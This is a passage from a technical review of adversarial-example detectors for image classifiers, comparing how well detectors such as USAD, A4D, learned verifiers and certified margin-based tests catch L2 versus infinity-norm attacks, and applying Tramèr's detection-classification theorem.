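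These L2 attacks are also larger than the ones most pixel-domain detectors miss. The smallest L2 budget is 0.19, nearly twice the median of about 0.10 for the best minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper's Carlini-Wagner attack also has a fixed budget. USAD therefore shows that L2 attacks aren't inherently hard to detect, but its power against the smallest ones is unknown.

The remaining evidence on batch size and ImageNet covers only the infinity norm. Against PGD at 4 grey levels, SAMMD, an earlier test that applies MMD to the classifier's features, had a power of 0.29 with 10 images and 0.83 with 50. USAD flagged every batch even with 10 images. When the attacker optimised against USAD as well, USAD's power fell to 0.82 with 10 images but stayed near 1 with 20. On ImageNet, USAD's power against PGD with a ResNet-50 was 0.22 at 1 grey level, 0.81 at 2 and 0.99 at 4, while with a vision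 transformer it was 1.00 at 1 grey level.

An attacker can weaken a batch test by sending fewer attacks. When only 10 of the 50 images were PGD attacks at 4 grey levels, USAD's power fell to 0.35. Variance discrepancy alone reached 0.78, so combining two measures, as USAD does, isn't always an advantage. A harmless change in the incoming photographs can also set off an alarm. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which images are attacks, so the defender still needs a way to judge single images.

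### Captions as a measure of noise

CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared feature space, where an image lies close to captions that describe it. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to build a detector called A4D. They find that even small perturbations shift an image's CLIP features, and the shift grows with the attack's budget.

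A4D measures the similarity between an image and ten captions, such as "An image with high-frequency noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean images to learn the normal range of each similarity and the direction in which the ten similarities vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

A4D doesn't use the attacked classifier, so it counts as a pixel-domain detector even though CLIP is a neural network. It also doesn't train on attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by their performance on a validation set that seems to have included attacks. The wording of the captions matters a great deal. For example, "A noisy image" hardly separated clean images from attacked ones.

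Krakover and colleagues published the method at the computer-vision conference ECCV 2026. They tested five infinity-norm attacks at 8/255 and two L2 attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Their main dataset was Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives AUCs for A4D and a simpler detector that estimates an image's noise from its wavelets, which describe fine detail at each position.

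| Attacked classifier | A4D: PGD | A4D: Square | A4D: Carlini-Wagner | A4D: DeepFool | Wavelets: PGD | Wavelets: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| ResNet34 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

A4D narrows the gap between the norms but doesn't close it. The wavelet detector performs at chance on the L2 attacks, while A4D does clearly better. Krakover and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but if the scores of clean and attacked images followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, A4D would catch between 12 and 45 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner images at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, depending on the classifier.

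A4D's scores on the L2 attacks vary between classifiers, even though A4D never uses the classifier. The difference must come from the attacked images, perhaps because some classifiers need larger changes to be fooled.

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap between the norms to the shape of the perturbations. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations follow the edges in the image, whereas PGD perturbations look more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. Krakover and colleagues support this by correlating the edges in each perturbation with those in the image. Their explanation fits the steganalysis result that changes in textured regions are harder to detect.

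Perturbation size could explain the gap equally well. On a 64 × 64 colour image, a perturbation with an L∞ bound of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 3.5, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner tend to produce smaller perturbations because they stop at the decision boundary.

### A verifier trained under one norm

Larger perturbations aren't always easier to detect, because a larger budget also gives an attacker who knows about the detector more room to evade it. The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) illustrates this.

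Their verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. During its training, an attacker uses PGD at 8/255 under the infinity norm to find images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, and whose inner-layer activations resemble the wrong class's "signature", the activations typical of genuine images of that class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

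In use, the classifier first predicts a class, and the verifier calculates its own probability for that class. The detector flags the image if

1 − (verifier's probability for the predicted class)

exceeds a threshold set separately for each class. The aim is to flag 5 per cent of clean images, and the measured rates were between 5.1 and 5.6 per cent. The signatures play no part at this stage.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Every attack targeted both the classifier and the verifier. The infinity-norm limit was again 8/255, and an L2 attack in the style of Carlini-Wagner had a limit of 3.0. These are the results at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent:

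| Dataset | PGD, infinity norm: detected | PGD: AUC | Carlini-Wagner style, L2: detected | Carlini-Wagner style: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 0.79 | 3% | 0.65 |
| SVHN | 42% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.72 |
| STL-10 | 47% | 0.80 | 62% | 0.88 |

The L2 attack almost always evades detection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on STL-10 it is easier to detect than PGD. The relative sizes of the perturbation budgets may explain this difference. On a 32 × 32 image, the 8/255 limit allows an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit of 3.0 allows about three times as much energy (squared L2 length). STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels. At that size, the 8/255 limit allows an L2 length of up to 5.2, so the L2 limit allows only about a third as much energy. The verifier took about four times as long per image on STL-10, which suggests that the images were larger.

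If this explanation is right, the attacker has the advantage under whichever norm has the larger budget. Other differences between the datasets may also contribute, since the classifier was 74 per cent accurate on STL-10 and 93 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10.

Training on infinity-norm attacks alone probably makes the L2 attacks harder to detect. The verifier did equally well on two other infinity-norm attacks that it hadn't seen in training, with AUCs of 0.79 on CIFAR-10. But the STL-10 verifier had the same kind of training, so the training norm can't explain why its result is reversed.

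The signatures don't improve detection. Removing them raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83 for PGD and from 0.65 to 0.66 for the L2 attack. Most of the detector's performance came from training against an attacker who targets the verifier. In one run without this training, the AUC for PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.01, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), another feature-based detector, compares an image's features with the typical features of each class in two ways, and flags the image if the two comparisons give different classes. Li and Shoukry tested it only on infinity-norm attacks, at 2 and 4 grey levels, so their results don't allow a comparison between norms. One of the detector's comparisons uses an L0 distance, but this counts features that differ, not pixels, so its use doesn't mean the results cover L0 attacks.

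### Detecting every attack within a radius

The detectors above can fail on an untried attack. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead look for a rule that provably flags every successful attack up to a chosen size.

Their proof uses the margin q(x), the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change. Moving the image a distance d changes the vector of scores by at most L·d. For an L2 attack with perturbation δ, they show that

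q(x + δ) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ − q(x)

Suppose the attack changes the label from cat to dog. The cat score starts at least q(x) above the dog score and ends at least q(x + δ) below it, so the difference between the two scores changes by at least q(x) + q(x + δ). The Lipschitz constant limits that change to √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and rearranging gives the formula.

The defender doesn't know the clean image, but that image's margin can't be negative, so an image altered by a successful attack of length ε or less has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that flags every image with a margin that small will catch all such attacks, but it will also flag any clean image with a margin in that range. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71.

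This guarantee requires a valid value of L for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues used SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. For ordinary classifiers, they estimated a local L because the known values are far too large to be useful. Their basic detector tries to change the image's label with a perturbation of its own, no longer than ε, and calculates this local L from the resulting drop in margin.

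With that estimate, their test flags an image exactly when the detector's own perturbation of it reaches or crosses the decision boundary. The clean original lies within ε of the attacked image and has a different label, so a perfect search of that radius would always find a change of label. The practical search can fail, so the formal guarantee for ordinary classifiers covers only 63 to 83 per cent of attacks on a CIFAR-10 VGG16 and 20 to 43 per cent on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

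The table gives the percentage of clean images that the detector flagged. The detector caught at least 97 per cent of the tested L2 attacks in every case.

| L2 limit | SortNet, CIFAR-10 (fully guaranteed) | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 29.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 31.5 | 74.8 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 58.5 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 | 95.0 | – | 54.8 | 25.0 |

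False alarms are common because many clean images also lie within ε of the boundary. Training the classifier to resist attack moves the boundary further from clean images. On VGG16 at a limit of 0.5, this training reduced the basic detector's false-positive rate from 92.7 to 29.8 per cent, while the detection rate stayed above 98 per cent.

### Converting a guarantee to another norm

The inequality also works for the infinity norm if 2 replaces √2 and L describes how the scores respond to changes measured in that norm. Zhang and colleagues tried an infinity-norm version on the CIFAR-10 VGG16. At 1.5 grey levels, it detected 99.5 per cent of attacks but also flagged 80 per cent of clean images. At 2 grey levels, it detected every attack but flagged 90.5 per cent of clean images.

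They describe these false-positive rates as much higher than under L2, but the budgets are also larger. Changes of 1.5 and 2 grey levels to every value have L2 lengths of 0.33 and 0.43. Under L2, the same kind of detector flagged 76 per cent of clean images at a length of 0.3 and 94 per cent at 0.5. At equal L2 lengths, the false-positive rates are therefore about the same under both norms.

An existing L2 guarantee can be converted with the inequality

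‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

If a detector catches every attack of L2 length r or less, it also catches every infinity-norm attack that changes each of the n input values by at most r/√n. This is the largest limit the guarantee covers, because changing every value by r/√n gives a perturbation of L2 length exactly r. Geometrically, the infinity-norm limit describes a cube whose corners must fit inside the ball covered by the L2 guarantee.

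An L2 guarantee of 0.5 is equivalent to an infinity-norm limit of 2.3 grey levels on a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.33 grey levels on a 224 × 224 image. The second limit is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Covering the customary 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 would take an L2 guarantee of 1.74, but SortNet's detector already flagged 95 per cent of clean images at a guarantee of 1.0.

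Calculating an infinity-norm guarantee directly gives only a slightly higher limit than converting an L2 guarantee. For a linear classifier, the relevant constant is ‖w‖₁ under the infinity norm and ‖w‖₂ under L2. With n Gaussian weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√n times ‖w‖₂, so the direct calculation would raise the limit from 2.3 grey levels to 2.9.

Converting a guarantee from the infinity norm to L2 loses just as much coverage. An infinity-norm guarantee of 8/255 covers L2 attacks only up to a length of 8/255, or 0.031, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one value. Most of the best minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 are longer than that.

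A detector may still catch attacks beyond its guaranteed radius. But if it searches only within an L2 distance of 0.1, it may not reach the boundary from a PGD image at 8/255 and will then accept the image as clean.

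## Detection when the attacker may choose the norm

A defender usually has to choose a detector and set its threshold before any attack, and the attacker can then use whichever norm the detector catches least often. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of infinity-norm PGD images but only 20 per cent of Carlini-Wagner L2 images. An attacker who knows this will use L2, so the defender should plan on catching 20 per cent.

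An attacker who can test the detector in private does slightly better by attacking each image under both norms and sending a version that evades detection. The detector then stops the attack only if it catches both versions, which in this example happens for between 19 and 20 per cent of images. With detection rates of 70 and 60 per cent, it would happen for between 30 and 60 per cent of images, depending on how often the detector misses the same images under both norms.

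### Requiring a detector to catch every attack

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested detectors in this all-or-nothing way. They attacked each image with several methods, discarded the versions that failed to fool the classifier, and counted the image as detected only if the detector flagged all the remaining versions. The attacks used up to four loss functions, including the usual cross-entropy and Gini impurity. An attack using Gini impurity tries to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, which moves the image towards the decision boundary.

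MEAD doesn't let the attacker mix norms, though. Granese and colleagues grouped the attacks by norm and limit, so no detector had to catch both an infinity-norm and an L2 version of the same image. Their scores show the cost of facing several attacks under one norm, and a test across norms would probably lower them further. These are average AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | L2, cross-entropy only | L2, all attacks | Infinity norm, cross-entropy only | Infinity norm, all attacks |
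|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Feature density and uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Most of feature squeezing's drop under L2 comes from the Gini attacks, on which its AUC was 0.74 when they were tested alone. Feature squeezing's scoring method may explain this. The class probabilities can move by almost 2, the maximum, if smoothing restores the correct label of an image that the classifier confidently mislabelled, but by only 1 if the classifier was evenly split between two classes.

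The detector had to handle as many as 12 or 13 attacks at once at each infinity-norm limit, but at most four under L2. The larger drops under the infinity norm therefore don't mean that these attacks are harder to detect. A fair comparison of norms would use the same number of attacks for each.

### A detector trained under one norm

The MEAD experiments also include L2 attacks with large fixed budgets, which the Fourier-detector studies left out. The detector based on natural scene statistics, a pixel-domain method, was trained only on infinity-norm PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels.

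*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) compares the scene-statistics detector with a combination of four small neural networks that take only the classifier's logits as input. These networks were also trained only on infinity-norm PGD, at about 32 grey levels, each on attacks using a different loss. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10. The scene-statistics detector's scores for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are the same in both columns because those attacks don't let the attacker choose the loss.

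| Attack | Scene statistics, cross-entropy only | Scene statistics, all losses | Four networks combined, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| PGD, L2 limit 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| PGD, L2 limit 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, infinity norm, 8 grey levels | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
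| The same three and Square Attack, 32 grey levels | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The scene-statistics detector improves from chance-level to near-perfect detection as the L2 budget grows, although it wasn't trained on L2 attacks. Its score of 0.89 on infinity-norm attacks at 8 grey levels, which can have an L2 length of up to 1.7, falls between its scores on L2 attacks of length 1.0 and 2.0. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.89 is for detecting three infinity-norm attacks at once. Still, the perturbation's L2 length seems to affect this detector's performance far more than the norm that bounds it.

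The last row shows that a detector trained on one attack can fail on another that uses the same norm. Square Attack also uses the infinity norm, but adding it to the group lowers the AUC to 0.09, so the detector rates at least one version of most attacked images as cleaner than a typical clean image. Training on PGD made the detector sensitive to fine noise, and Square Attack's blocks of constant colour probably have the opposite effect on the statistics it uses.

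The four networks are combined by a rule that guards against the worst case. If network k gives a probability qₖ that the image is an attack, the combined probability q is the one that minimises the largest divergence from any network:

min over q of max over k of [ qₖ ln(qₖ/q) + (1 − qₖ) ln((1 − qₖ)/(1 − q)) ]

Only the highest and lowest of the four outputs affect the result. If the networks give 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95, the rule gives 0.47, whereas a simple average would give 0.28. One high output therefore counts for about as much as three low ones, which helps when each network detects a different attack but also lets a single false alarm raise the score.

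None of these detectors is ready for use. The combined detector had to flag 60 per cent of clean images to catch 95 per cent of the infinity-norm groups at 8 grey levels, and 92 per cent of clean images to catch the same share for Carlini-Wagner.

### False alarms from several detectors

A defender could instead run a separate detector for each norm and flag an image if any of them detects an attack. If three detectors each have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and their errors are independent, a clean image passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the system flags 14.3 per cent of clean images. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each detector's false-positive rate must be 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7 per cent. The total would be lower if the detectors wrongly flagged many of the same images, such as noisy photographs. However the errors are correlated, the total cannot exceed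 the sum of the three rates.

The stricter threshold lowers the detection rate more for a weak detector than for a strong one, and an attacker who can choose the norm will target the weak detector. Under the same Gaussian assumption as in earlier sections, lowering the false-positive rate from 5 to 1.7 per cent reduces a detection rate of 99 per cent to 97 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent to 32 per cent.

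The defender therefore shouldn't divide the allowed false alarms equally among the detectors. If two of them separate their attacks from clean images well enough to each run at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the third can run at 4.8 per cent and still catch 49 per cent of its attacks. The entropy rule of Li and colleagues avoids a fixed division by using whichever detector is more certain, but the defender still has to measure the rule's total false-positive rate on clean images.

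### Choosing attacks for a test

Nobody can test a detector on every attack, so it helps to know which attacks are interchangeable. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli tried to group 12 attacks by the changes they make. They ran 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of two classifiers and measured every perturbation with four norms and eight measures of image quality. They then checked whether attacks with similar measurements also had similar success and detection rates.

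In tests by Puccetti and colleagues, similar attacks mostly did not give consistent detection results. FGSM, BIM and PGD made similar changes, but a model that predicted detection from the measurements of other attacks failed on PGD. The most consistent pair was Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which both search along the decision boundary using only the classifier's labels. The team concluded that leaving out almost any attack could make a test misleading.

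The detection rates for feature squeezing and MagNet suggest another reason for the poor match. MagNet flags images that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce well. Both detectors had a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent.

| Attack | Settings listed (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Caught by MagNet | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε from 0.01 to 10 | 99% | 100% |
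| BIM | ε from 0.001 to 0.1 | 63% | 65% |
| FGSM | ε from 0.001 to 0.01 | 6% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | κ from 1 to 50 | 73% | 78% |
| DeepFool | Up to 300 steps | 3% | 4% |

The first three attacks all limit the infinity norm, yet their detection rates range from 4 to 100 per cent, in the same order as their largest budgets. Carlini-Wagner, an L2 attack, is much easier to detect than FGSM here, probably because its high κ requires larger perturbations. The detectors caught nearly every PGD image, which left almost no variation for a model to predict. The study gives good reason not to choose attacks by name, but it doesn't show that perturbation size is uninformative.

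In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues released ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for L0, L1, L2 and the infinity norm, which make it easier to cover each norm. Each ensemble keeps the smallest successful perturbation its attacks find for each image. It comes in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the classifier per image. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles with a greedy procedure that repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per extra pass. The L0 ensemble relies mainly on *σ-zero*, and the infinity-norm ensemble mainly on a minimum-norm version of PGD.

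The ensembles test classifiers, but a detector's developer could also use the images they produce. These would include infinity-norm attacks that stop at the decision boundary, which most detection studies lack. The developer would still need fixed-budget attacks to test the detector on images deep inside the wrong class. The ensembles also look for the smallest perturbation, which isn't always the hardest to detect, because detection depends partly on where the perturbation is placed.

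### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a system that robustly detects attacks up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks up to ε/2, though this classifier may be impractical to compute.

Here the system is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a clean image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects the image. The new classifier works as follows:

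1. Run the system on the incoming image x̂. If the system accepts it, output the label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, since x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

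d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the system's label for x′ is correct as well.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any metric, including the infinity norm, L2 and the number of changed pixels. It doesn't cover patches, because patch size isn't a metric. A single patch that covers two small patches in opposite corners must be larger than the two combined, which violates the triangle inequality.

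The argument is more complicated when the attacker may choose the norm, because the attack might use half of an infinity-norm budget and the search might use half of an L2 budget, putting x′ outside both original limits. To get one classifier that resists attacks in both norms, the system must also withstand these mixed perturbations.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because up to 9^3,072 images lie within 4 grey levels of a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr argues that the construction still matters because it needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers.

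The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that resists attacks up to ε/2, a detector can reject every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If the detector accepted an attack of size ε, the midpoint between the clean and attacked images would have to have both images' labels. This detector also rejects clean images near the boundary, so it can be less accurate on clean images than the classifier.

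### Checking detection claims

To apply the theorem to a published detector, Tramèr uses a simple bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − clean error

where clean error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels. An AUC isn't enough for this calculation. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, a false-negative rate of 19 per cent and a clean error of 5 per cent, at an L2 limit of 4.0. That implies a classifier with at least 56 per cent robust accuracy at 2.0, where the best known classifier of 2021 managed 10 per cent. Of the 14 detection papers that he examined, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known.

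One of these detectors, feature squeezing, had ImageNet results that implied 67 per cent robust accuracy at an L2 length of 0.5, against 54 per cent for the best classifier in the comparison. Most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks, whereas the theorem covers every perturbation within the limit. Attackers who took the detector into account have since defeated many published detectors.

The thresholds for a surprising claim have risen since then. The next table gives more recent figures, the first from the RobustBench ranking and the others from the 30 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested.

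| A detector's claimed limit | Limit for the implied classifier | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 16/255 | 8/255 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, infinity norm, 8/255 | 4/255 | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, L2, 6.0 | 3.0 | 31.3% |

A CIFAR-10 detection claim at the usual 8/255 is compared with classifiers at 4/255. The best of these classifiers scored about 79 per cent in 2021. Today's best score is probably higher, since the best result at 8/255 has risen by almost nine points since then.

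The Fourier detector of Lorenz and colleagues missed no CIFAR-10 attacks at 8/255 and flagged 4 per cent of clean images. Assuming a clean error of 5 per cent, those results would imply 91 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, a breakthrough, if the detector also caught all smaller perturbations. But the epsilon sweep showed that a detector trained at 8 grey levels misses most changes of one grey level, which the 8/255 limit also allows. The implied accuracy therefore doesn't hold even against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. On ImageNet, where the detector flagged 29 per cent of clean images, the same calculation with a clean error of 20 per cent gives only about 50 per cent, which is unremarkable.

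Results with mathematical guarantees closely fit the factor of two between the classifier's and detector's perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier with 39 per cent guaranteed robust accuracy at 4/255 with a detector that had 37 per cent at 8/255. When the limits were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33 and 32 per cent.

### Robust training for small changes, detection for large ones

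Since detectors do best on large perturbations, a defender might train the classifier to resist small ones and use a detector for the rest. Rojas (2025) uses this argument to defend the detector in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*. Several "student" networks learn to imitate the features of a fixed "teacher" network on clean images, and the detector flags images on which the students disagree with the teacher. Rojas expects small attacks to get low anomaly scores and suggests robust training and formal verification for handling them.

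Robust training and detection should help each other. On CIFAR-10, robust training raises the median length of the best L2 attacks from about 0.10 to at least 0.67. In the noise model with σ = 5, an attack of length 0.10 raises the average squared residual by less than 1 per cent, while one of length 0.67 raises it by 38 per cent. The scene-statistics detector's AUC also rose from 0.50 to 0.84 as the L2 limit increased from 0.125 to 1.0. However, when Lorenz tested the Fourier detector on DeepFool images, it performed little better with a robustly trained network.

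Robust training also leaves some images vulnerable. A network with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 8 grey levels is open to attack on a quarter of images, some of which need only a very small change. The robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 networks tested by Scionis and colleagues show that training under one norm may do little to protect against attacks under another.

| Norm used in training | Infinity norm, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
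|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 67.9% | 70.1% | 9.5% |
| L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

If the attacker can choose the norm, the network trained under the infinity norm withstands attacks on at most 9.5 per cent of images. The network trained under L2 does best, at no more than 43.6 per cent. It outperforms the one trained on all three norms, but the networks differ in design and age, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A detector paired with the infinity-norm network would have to concentrate on sparse attacks, which L1 limits favour.

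By Tramèr's theorem, adding a detector should only roughly double the range of perturbations that a robust classifier covers against an attacker who knows the whole system, and larger perturbations may still get through. When Rojas gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the detector still worked on two of four datasets, but every detector tested failed on the other two. Using a robust classifier for small perturbations and a detector for larger ones makes most sense against attackers who use standard tools with large perturbation budgets and don't know that a detector is there.

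### What a test report should state

A detection rate means little without a description of the perturbations behind it. A report should give at least the following for each attack:

- **Norm and budget.** State the limit in grey levels or on the 0-to-1 scale, and include smaller budgets as well as the customary one.
- **L2 length.** Give the median and spread of the measured lengths, whatever norm the attack used, along with the image size. This allows comparisons between norms at equal energy.
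- **Stopping rule.** Say whether the attack stops at the first wrong label or continues to the limit, and give κ for Carlini-Wagner attacks.
- **Rounding.** Say whether the images have whole-number pixel values, and whether they still fooled the classifier after rounding.
- **False-positive rate.** Give detection rates at a fixed rate such as 1 per cent, measured for the whole system if it combines detectors. Adding the classifier's clean error allows a check against Tramèr's bound.
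- **The attacker's knowledge.** Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who know nothing about the detector, those who know its type and the features it uses, and those who know everything about it.

In an example entry with made-up numbers, PGD runs on CIFAR-10 for 40 steps with no early stopping, under an infinity-norm bound of 8 grey levels. The perturbations have a median L2 length of 1.3, and the attacked images are rounded to whole grey levels and retested. The detector catches 96 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false positive rate, and the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The next entry could describe an L2 attack with the same median length.
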